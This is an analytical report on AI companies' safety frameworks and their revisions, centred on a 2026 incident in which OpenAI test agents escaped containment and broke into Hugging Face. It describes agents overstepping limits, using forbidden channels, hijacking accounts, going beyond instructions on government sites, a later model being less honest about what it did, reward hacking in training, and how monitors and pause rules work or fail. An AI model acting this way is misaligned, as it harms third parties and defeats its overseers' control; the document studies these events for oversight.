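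When the evidence was unclear, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed. It found the ASL-3 safeguards manageable. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would lead governments and rival companies to act, but they were not persuaded by ambiguous results. The US government had meanwhile shifted its focus to economic growth and competition.

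Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the later requirements. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its commitment in name by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to satisfy. Instead it openly announced that it was changing the commitment, which was better.

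Any company can argue that pausing alone would increase the total risk. Suppose a careful developer's own models add 1 percentage point to the annual risk of catastrophe, while its safety research and example reduce the risk from its rivals from 10 points to 8, for a total of 9. If the developer stops and loses its influence, the total rises to 10, and the least careful companies set the pace of development. But if its influence removes only half a point, the total is 10.5 if it continues and 10 if it stops, so pausing is safer. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the company estimating them makes money if it concludes that it should continue.

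Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It already knew about the problem in 2023, when it rejected comparisons with rivals for fear of a race to the bottom. Over the next two and a half years, it learned that governments were slow to act and that the tests were inconclusive. These findings are relevant, but they are mostly about politics and measurement and do not suggest that the models were less dangerous than Anthropic had thought.

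Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the new policy within Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was not at the company when it made the original promises. His view has some merit, because a company that writes detailed rules for systems nobody has built will get many of them wrong, and may then spend its effort on satisfying bad rules. A public goal can still push staff to work harder on safety. But a company only has to report that it missed a goal, while missing one of the old requirements meant it had to stop.

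### What the critics say is missing

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, gave seven experts evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 for its July index. Anthropic scored highest with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. The reviewers called the retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat, and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal Safety Advisory Group.

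The grades are less useful for measuring this retreat. Anthropic kept its overall grade of C+ from the previous edition despite dropping its best-known promise. Each grade averages the reviewers' judgments on many other matters, such as watermarking and whistleblower protection. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, had promised less in the first place, so they had fewer commitments to weaken. The index also counts whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized, so it partly measures agreement with the institute.

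The frameworks were weak even before the 2026 revisions. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52%. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept or specified the capability level at which it would pause. These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company with a thin document may still act carefully. But they suggest that many promises were too vague for anyone to show that a company had broken them.

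Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, object to AI companies setting the thresholds at all. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they point out that the nuclear industry and the military developed accepted limits on risk, and that engineers must show a system stays within them. They argue that AI companies have replaced these limits with vaguer ideas of their own, and have used talk of an arms race to justify lower standards for military AI. On this view, the companies' original frameworks already departed from an existing standard, so comparing successive versions misses the biggest change.

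This criticism is most persuasive for weapons and power plants, where established standards exist. It is less helpful for a model that might speed up AI research, because no older industry has a limit for that. It also applies to the laws now being built on company frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says the frameworks have served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI published a separate document on its legal compliance in May 2026 and explained that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis for how it managed the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). If a law mainly requires a company to publish its framework, the company can lower its own standard and still comply.

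### Learning or drift

On the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed, stricter rules after new safety information suggest learning, and looser rules after competitive events suggest drift. They also expect drift to strengthen any clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals. These are the main revisions:

| Date and company | What changed | Stated reason | Nearby events |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Autonomy threshold became a checkpoint; less frequent tests; new threshold for AI research | A year's experience with the policy | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet released a week later |
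| February 2025, Google DeepMind | Adoption of safeguards may depend on rivals | Some safeguards need to be universal | Weapons pledge dropped the same day; Gemini 2.0 widely released the next |
| March 2025, Anthropic | New thresholds; promise to define the next level in advance dropped | Abilities do not come in neat levels | First ASL-3 safeguards seven weeks later |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion dropped; clause on rivals added; misalignment covered | Focus on severe and measurable risks | o3 released the next day |
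| May 2025, Anthropic | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Theft by insiders not the main danger | Claude Opus 4 released eight days later |
| September 2025, Google DeepMind | Manipulation and misalignment added | Research on these risks | Gemini 3 released two months later |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Promise to pause alone ended; more reporting | Ambiguous tests, slow governments and careless rivals | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out its AI research threshold |
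| August 2026, OpenAI | Rewrite announced; monitoring and security tightened | Models becoming more capable | Hugging Face breach in July; Astra released 16 days after the announcement |

Four of the eight revisions came within two weeks before a major release by the same company. This looks suspicious but could be chance, because AI companies release models often. If a company launches a model every eight weeks, a revision on a random date has a one in four chance of falling in the two weeks before a launch. Four or more of the eight revisions would then fall in that window by chance about 11% of the time. A company may also have an innocent reason to update its policy before a release, because that is when its staff apply the rules and discover their flaws.

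The companies' stated reasons are more informative about whether a change reflects learning or drift. Google cited research when it added new risks in September 2025, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring after a real breach and a worrying test result. Both changes fit the learning explanation. Companies justified making their commitments depend on rivals with arguments about competition, which fits the drift explanation better. Anthropic told Business Insider that its 2026 decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

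Anthropic's rewrite shows why the test cannot settle every case. The company had difficulty ruling out that its models had reached the AI research threshold, which was both new safety information and a sign that it was nearing a limit that could soon slow it down. Both explanations therefore predict a revision in February 2026 and differ only over its direction. That direction was mixed, because Anthropic increased what it must disclose and reduced what it must do. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all moved towards letting their rivals' behaviour affect when they must stop.

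Eight revisions by three companies are not enough to establish how common drift is, or that competition caused it. The companies watch one another, so they are not independent cases, and a clause adopted by one may have made the next easier to justify. The table omits minor revisions, including three later updates to Anthropic's policy. The companies followed their own procedures for making changes, but this does not rule out drift, since NASA's managers also signed proper waivers for the O-rings.

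OpenAI's promised rewrite will be a better test because people can state in advance what each explanation predicts. If the company has learned from Astra, the new framework should specify, before the next Critical model arrives, safeguards at least as strict as those the company improvised in August. If standards are drifting, the level that once meant "halt further development" will become an ordinary stage in releasing a model.

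## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: warnings before it and changes after it

OpenAI tightened its safety rules in the summer of 2026 after the kind of event that people in AI safety had long debated in the abstract. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and reached some credentials and internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

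### The argument over warning shots

Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no such event would settle anything. He cited an experiment in which psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. The smoke was reported by 75% of students who sat alone, but by only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He expected no equivalent for advanced AI, so people who worried about it would look foolish until very late.

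Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, doubted in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that governments would respond better to an AI accident than they had to Covid-19. The pandemic had killed millions of people, and governments had still not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. He thought fewer people would understand an AI accident.

Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, was more hopeful. She replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that groups often act on ambiguous dangers without any single alarm. People who hoped for a warning shot often cited Sputnik. After the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, the United States set up a new defence research agency in about four months and passed the law creating NASA in about ten.

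The incident tests both views because it did limited harm and showed how something worse could happen. But Yudkowsky was writing about signs that human-level AI is near, and a break-in is only indirect evidence of that.

### Eight weeks of signals

In late May 2026, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages through a channel it was not supposed to use, and saw agents reaching the internet despite being barred from it. At about the same time, agents were hijacking Hugging Face user accounts and probing the site for weaknesses, according to researchers cited in CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have known about the probing.

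On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the agents. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal server that the tests relied on. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one route that the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. Then the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI dates the rebuilding to 8 July, and by that day agents had found another way onto the internet.

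The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to co-founder Thomas Wolf. Hugging Face stopped it, brought in the FBI and published an account on 16 July that blamed an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI realized only afterwards that the agents were its own, The Decoder reported. For three days after Hugging Face's post, agents were still working their way into OpenAI's network. An alert led OpenAI's security team to them on 19 July. The team linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

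In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate but omitted the signals from May and June, which OpenAI disclosed five weeks later, on 26 August, in the document where it called the incident a warning shot. In that document it admitted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report it released the same day used "could have" instead.

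From the first unauthorized internet access on OpenAI's timeline, 26 May, to the alert that finally stopped the agents was 54 days.

Two OpenAI employees had also emailed top executives months before the incident to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, the New York Times reported on 29 September (carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that OpenAI added no safeguards. According to the article, OpenAI also at first disregarded reports from outside researchers who had found ways to read staff messages.

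OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has channels for staff to raise concerns, and acts promptly on flaws that researchers submit, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the same article. He added that OpenAI recognized it had to improve faster.

The New York Times saw the emails, but the claim that nothing changed comes only from the two employees. As with the Columbia emails, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many equally worried messages were about tests that went smoothly. Still, OpenAI's findings support the substance of this warning. The company's automated monitors read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the evaluations that led to the break-in.

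OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably a little optimistic, because the company had used its investigation of the same incident to make the monitors better at catching such behaviour.

### How well the four mechanisms fit

Barkett and colleagues' four mechanisms explain parts of this record, though none of them covers all of it.

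Production pressure fits the emails best. When executives were asked for more monitoring, they cited the release schedule, much as Mulloy complained the night before the Challenger launch that NASA might have to wait until April. Production pressure fits the July incident less well, because an internal research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI never meant to release that model, so a release date cannot have directly hurried its tests. OpenAI has not said why the tests resumed so soon after the server crash.

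Structural secrecy fits the observations in May. A team saw something important that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about. The team treated the crash as a security fault in one server and missed its wider meaning, that agents were cooperating to get around their limits. But at NASA each level passed an optimistic summary up to the next, whereas at OpenAI the observation seems not to have moved up at all. Division of labour also cannot explain what happened to the two employees' emails, which went directly to the company's top leaders.

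OpenAI had false assurance about its defences because it had tested and validated the environment that was supposed to contain the agents. After the crash, staff repaired the damage they could see and went back to work, much as NASA closed a foam anomaly in 1983 once technicians had replaced the tiles. But NASA's engineers knew about the erosion and the foam, and came to accept both over a long series of safe landings. At OpenAI only the decision of 27 June resembles this, and it came a week before the crash. Alerts may also have been easy to discount during a test in which models were told to hack. If nobody at OpenAI noticed the agents' harmless probing of Hugging Face in May, it cannot have reassured anyone there.

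The last mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, fits the incident least. No regulator or outside reviewer had the power to stop OpenAI's internal tests, so there was little to erode. The result was similar to eroded oversight, though: OpenAI's own staff judged its tests, and the victim noticed the attack first. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated only afterwards, at OpenAI's invitation.

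The weeks before the break-in therefore look more like Barry Turner's idea of warning signs that build up unread than like Vaughan's normalization of deviance. The case for normalization depends on a longer history. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some staff had raised concerns about security practices since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Years of complaints without a serious breach could have made weak security seem normal, but showing that would take internal records of how the company answered each complaint, and only fragments of those are public.

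### Two pauses and three decisions about Astra

OpenAI's response went on for three months and included more than one pause:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Paused the training of its latest models meant for release, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, its next model, and slowed the release |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run, on hold since the incident |
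| 1 September | Declared that Astra did meet the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 25 September | Paused training of its latest models again |
| 28 September | Held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 23 October | Announced that training had resumed, without internet access |

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety, and pointed out that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical level. The dates suggest that public embarrassment over the attack, rather than this threshold, prompted the first pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 28 July that the attack had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical ten days later.

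The threshold itself did have consequences. After 7 August OpenAI extended its monitoring, which already covered Astra's training and testing, to every use of the model with tools. It also kept much of the work on Astra paused until that work could move to more secure systems. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had told the US administration about the delay. Smaller runs continued under the stricter rules, so development did not stop altogether.

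On 25 July, Fortune (2026) quoted safety experts who thought the hack showed that OpenAI's models had already passed the company's own red line. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes the ability to devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI later described Astra as the first model it had placed at that level, so it had not placed the model behind the attack there. That decision can be defended, since Hugging Face may not count as a well-defended target, and OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted the research model, so the label would have changed little. But it was awkward that a model that had broken into another company without being told to was still officially rated below Critical.

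The new safeguards took substantial computing power and time. OpenAI estimated that its monitors used about 20% as much computing power as the work they watched. The pauses also lasted longer than the phrase "a two-week pause" suggests. If the largest run stopped when the first pause began in late July and again on 25 September, it was idle for about two thirds of the time between late July and 23 October.

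OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the hacking evaluation and added decoy systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's latest public model in July, went after the decoys in 56% of trials when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had been training its models against exactly the behaviour that caused the incident, and a model can learn to avoid a familiar kind of misbehaviour without becoming more trustworthy in general.

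The improvement seemed fragile in the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It was more persistent than Astra, and researchers testing it found that it was less honest about what it had done and more willing to proceed without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had planned to release it in October. 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布下一代新模型GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, described the release as cancelled, not delayed, and said OpenAI would concentrate on the safety of future, more capable models.

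OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that the company had learned something, because no hacking threshold required it to do so. It withheld the finished model the day before its annual developer conference, where it had launched new models in the past, on the grounds that the model misled users and overstepped its instructions. Earlier in the year, a company under pressure might have called those ordinary flaws and released the model.

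The September pause supports the same conclusion. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it came hours after the company disclosed incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one, agents used developer keys they had found to collect Department of Education data, all of it public. The Wall Street Journal gave a more immediate reason for the pause, that an agent had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, whereas much more alarming behaviour in May and June had gone on for weeks, though one fast detection does not show how many incidents the monitoring misses. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI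 barred internet access when training resumed.

### Was it only poor containment?

Some people thought the alarm was misplaced. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's July statement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". On this view, OpenAI had presented an embarrassing security failure as proof of how powerful its products were. Parts of the statement did read like an advertisement, and it invited security teams to apply for access to the models. But the suspicion is harder to maintain after OpenAI published the warnings it had missed in August and withheld a model in September.

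Others blamed the containment. The agents had orders to hack, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products and was not running its monitors. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of Abundant Security, told the New York Times that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown fast and cared more about beating rivals than protecting its infrastructure. OpenAI's findings give this explanation some support. With the software and instructions of its public products in place, models were over 100 times less likely to attack the test's infrastructure.

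Weak containment does not explain why the agents tried to leave. OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around a broken tool or copying a hidden answer. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized, and went ahead. Others refused to take part, so the set-up did not make the behaviour inevitable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, blamed both weak security and careless training that left the models inclined to do dangerous things. He thought other companies were little better.

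Kokotajlo's diagnosis has the most evidence behind it. Containment was easier to fix, and OpenAI fixed much of it quickly. But better containment would not have prevented the incidents on government websites, which involved agents doing ordinary research that nobody had asked to hack, or the problems with GPT-6.1, which appeared after the company had improved its training.

Even if the sceptics are right that poor containment caused the incident, standards may still have drifted. The two employees had complained about poor monitoring of tests, so in that case the warning that executives dismissed was the relevant one.

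### Other companies

Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, and the New York Times later reported that Google's had too. The newspaper counted more than a dozen episodes at OpenAI, the most of any company, in which its systems had tried to break into organizations, concealed mistakes, invented data or published files without permission. More disclosures could mean worse behaviour or more candour, and a company that doesn't monitor its tests would report nothing.

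The number of disclosures also risks making breakouts seem less alarming. A breakout would have been unthinkable in 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 it had become a recognized type of incident. People who learn that every leading laboratory has had one may conclude that the industry has a serious problem, or that breakouts are a normal part of testing powerful models.

In late July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed a letter calling for US government action. By mid-August all the frontier companies had signed a letter titled Pacing the Frontier. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), they chose "pacing" as a milder word than "pausing", and OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, but "neither is stopping".

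Anthropic changed its position within about two weeks. When OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. By 1 September, Kahn (2026) had reported that Anthropic had temporarily paused some training. The company had withdrawn its promise to pause back in February, so it had no formal obligation to do this and can end the pause whenever it wants.

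This partly contradicts Yudkowsky. Employees and executives of rival companies jointly said in public that AI might be moving too fast, which is close to the shared permission to worry that he thought would never come. But that permission came mostly from people inside the industry. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published the week after the disclosure, a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic complained that few people seemed ready to face what had happened. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled critics who used to dismiss predictions about AI for requiring billions of dollars of computing power to appear as if by "magic". Companies had since raised the money by ordinary means.

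### What governments did

State officials in the United States acted first. In late August the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents. It is unclear what crime, if any, they could charge. Hutchins noted that hacking is generally a crime only if someone breaks in knowingly, and OpenAI may never have intended to attack Hugging Face.

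President Trump sent mixed signals. In late September he agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, October 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

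A proposed AI Kill Switch Act was circulating in Congress by August. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Neither bill had become law by early December. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), Casar has called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. After the Democrats won both houses in the November elections, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

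So far Soares has been closer to right about governments. Four and a half months after the disclosure, the United States had a task force, several investigations and some bills, but no new federal limit on what a company may train or release. It may be too early to call the matter settled, because the law creating NASA took nearly ten months after Sputnik, which would correspond to May 2027. But creating a space agency helped politicians who wanted to go faster, while rules on AI development would slow down an industry that the president wants to keep ahead of China. International competition helped create NASA, but it now works against a strong response.

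### Did the strategy change?

OpenAI now monitors more, isolates its tests better, and has shown that it will stop a training run or withhold a model, but it still intends to build ever more capable systems on a competitive schedule. It released GPT-6 Astra 44 days after the first disclosure, initially to a limited set of organizations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far and was its first model trained with significant supervision from other models.

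People who think the threshold worked can point out that it was not meant to end development. OpenAI slowed down, added safeguards and then went ahead, as planned under the framework, much as an aircraft carrier halts flights to look for a lost tool without cancelling its deployment. People who fear that the next incident could be irreversible have reason to worry, because OpenAI decided for itself what was adequate, and less than eight weeks after the break-in the leading AI developers were competing much as before.

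Ajeya Cotra, who rated METR's November report a bigger update than the Hugging Face attack, falls between the two. Her ranking makes sense if she already expected agents to misbehave, since an event she had predicted should not change her mind much. By the same reasoning, the incident should have mattered most to people who had thought such behaviour far-fetched, but they had the least reason to follow the details.

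OpenAI has said that it expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Repeated pauses would be a good sign if each ends only after the company has found and removed a cause, as it tried to do in October. But NASA also stopped after anomalies, reviewed them and flew again, and Mulloy's launch constraint on the boosters was waived before every flight. What OpenAI requires before it restarts, and whether anyone can refuse a restart, will show whether its pauses are different. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October say that it punished them for speaking up about safety, which the company denies (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

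## Fixing thresholds in advance and deciding who may change them

OpenAI decided which safeguards Astra needed while it was preparing to release the model. A company that commits in advance makes such decisions before anyone knows which answer will be convenient.

A useful commitment specifies what evidence will count, what will follow from it and who will judge. Suppose a developer announces in January that an outside laboratory will give its next model ten named hacking tasks. If the model solves five or more, the company will not release it until it has passed a specified security review. In June the model solves six. Some staff don't find this very alarming, since the previous model solved four and nothing happened. But they now have to argue openly for breaking a promise. Without the commitment, they could have called the result "a concern we are monitoring". If the product team had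 graded the tasks, it would probably have marked doubtful answers in its own favour.

Committing in advance also helps prevent slow updating. The colleague in the first section's example judged ten warning signs one at a time and never moved from a 10% belief. Someone who had promised to keep a running total, and to act when it reached a stated number, would have avoided that mistake.

### If-then commitments

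Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the main proposal of this kind for AI. He had worked with METR in 2023 on the idea behind the companies' safety frameworks. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or further development if those safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

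He calls capability X a tripwire. In his main example, a model trips the wire if it can coach someone with a college education but no special expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months, to a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably withholds this help from a determined user. It must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

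Testing for this tripwire is hard because the decisive experiment would be to have volunteers build a weapon. Researchers could instead have them practise the difficult steps with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. The common method is to quiz the model on biology and chemistry. This can show that a model is far from the tripwire, but Anthropic found that it cannot show that a model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests that developers leave a buffer by acting when easy tests show that the tripwire may be near. The buffer also allows for the possibility that better prompting or new tools will later bring out abilities the tests missed.

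An if-then commitment can appeal to people who disagree about when danger will arrive. Those who expect dangerous models next year can sign it expecting safeguards soon, and those who expect no dangerous models can sign it expecting to accept little more than the cost of testing. The sceptics and worriers who argued for two months in 2023 without converging could have signed the same commitment.

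Karnofsky also admitted that the method suits a small number of discrete catastrophes better than harm that builds up over many small incidents. This is a serious gap, because normalization of deviance works through incidents that each seem too small to act on. A developer could partly close it by setting a tripwire on the number of incidents. For example, it could promise to halt a line of testing if agents escape their test environments three times in a year, however harmless each escape was.

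### Ten small steps

Suppose each review of a safety policy may accept up to 10% more risk than the last accepted level. After ten quarterly reviews, or two and a half years, the company could be accepting about 2.6 times its original limit (1.1 to the tenth power), even though no single review raised the level by more than 10%. If the company measures each proposal against the original limit instead, no review can accept more than 1.1 times that limit.

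NASA judged new O-ring damage against damage it had already accepted. Companies can also drift together by measuring themselves against one another. Suppose two rivals take turns, each accepting 10% more risk than the other. After ten turns they accept about 2.6 times the original risk, yet each can truthfully say it never went more than 10% beyond its competitor. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively.

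Real policies seldom set numerical limits. Many of those in the study use words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and a company can stretch the meaning of "acceptable" without editing its policy. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit helps because outsiders can see when a company weakens it.

A fixed reference still lets a company correct an original limit that turns out to be wrong. But the company should report how far it has moved from its first policy as well as from its previous one. A limit that is 10% looser than last year's can also be 2.6 times the original.

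When nobody wrote down a standard at the time, people sometimes try to reconstruct one. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that developers act on the promises they would have made a few years ago. It presents an imagined 2020 list of signs of deception or misalignment that would trigger a pause, and concludes that companies should pause now because models have done, or nearly done, everything on the list. This is a good way for people to check whether their own standards have slipped, but a poor rule, because an author who already knows what models have done can choose the imagined promises to suit the conclusion. Documents that companies published, such as Anthropic's 2023 policy, are much better evidence of what they once thought.

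### What happened when heart researchers had to commit

Medical trials offer evidence from outside AI. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. If the drug does nothing and researchers check ten unrelated outcomes, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can present that benefit as the trial's result. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers must declare the main outcome in advance.

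*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

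Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, which is close to the rate before registration.

Other things besides registration changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less to add. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Journals demanded fuller reporting. Twelve of the later trials had begun before the 1997 law, so their researchers cannot have registered them at the start.

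Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one explanation for the decline, that later trials compared new treatments with effective drugs more often than with placebos. Judging by their list of trials, a change in the outcomes measured doesn't fully explain it either. About half of the earlier trials used an intermediate main outcome, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the later ones. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the share showing a benefit still fell, from seven of 14 to one of 21.

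Experiments can isolate the effect of committing to criteria in advance. In *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), participants considered male and female applicants for jobs that people associate with one sex. They rated the two applicants' strengths similarly, but decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred sex had. When they committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. Redefining a job's requirements to fit a preferred applicant is close to changing a safety test to fit the model one wants to release, although the experiments concerned individuals judging job applicants, with far less at stake.

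The comparison between trials and AI thresholds is imperfect. Registration commits researchers to one way of reading a result, and they can still publish a disappointing one, whereas a capability threshold may commit a company to giving up revenue. Researchers also declare their outcomes in a registry that somebody else runs, and many leading journals refuse unregistered trials, while an AI company can rewrite its own policy. Doctors know how to count heart attacks, but nobody has settled how to measure whether a model could help build a weapon. The trials are therefore fairly good evidence that freedom to choose the test afterwards distorts conclusions, but much weaker evidence that companies will keep commitments that reduce their revenue.

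### Who has to prove what

A commitment also has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, calls this a "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where a company cannot make a good case that the risk is low or a compelling case that it is high. Anthropic's tests of biological risk left the company in this zone for more than nine months after it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

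The default determines whether safeguards are in place during those nine months. They are if the company must add them unless someone shows that the model is safe, but not if it may carry on without them unless someone shows that the model is dangerous. NASA applied the second default the night before Challenger's launch.

OpenAI adopted the stricter kind of default after the Hugging Face incident, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August. Automated monitors alert the company's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot determine within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation. Under this rule, the staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June would first have had to conclude that a real alarm was false.

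On 26 August, OpenAI described the rule more narrowly, saying that it applies to "the most severe alerts" and that responders are "expected" to pause. A team tired of interruptions could follow this rule and still avoid most pauses by grading alerts lower, so it matters who decides which alerts are severe. OpenAI also said that it was clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and that it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

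The rule has no effect if the monitors raise no alarm. OpenAI's monitors depend heavily on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune pointed to research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions when they write out their reasoning.

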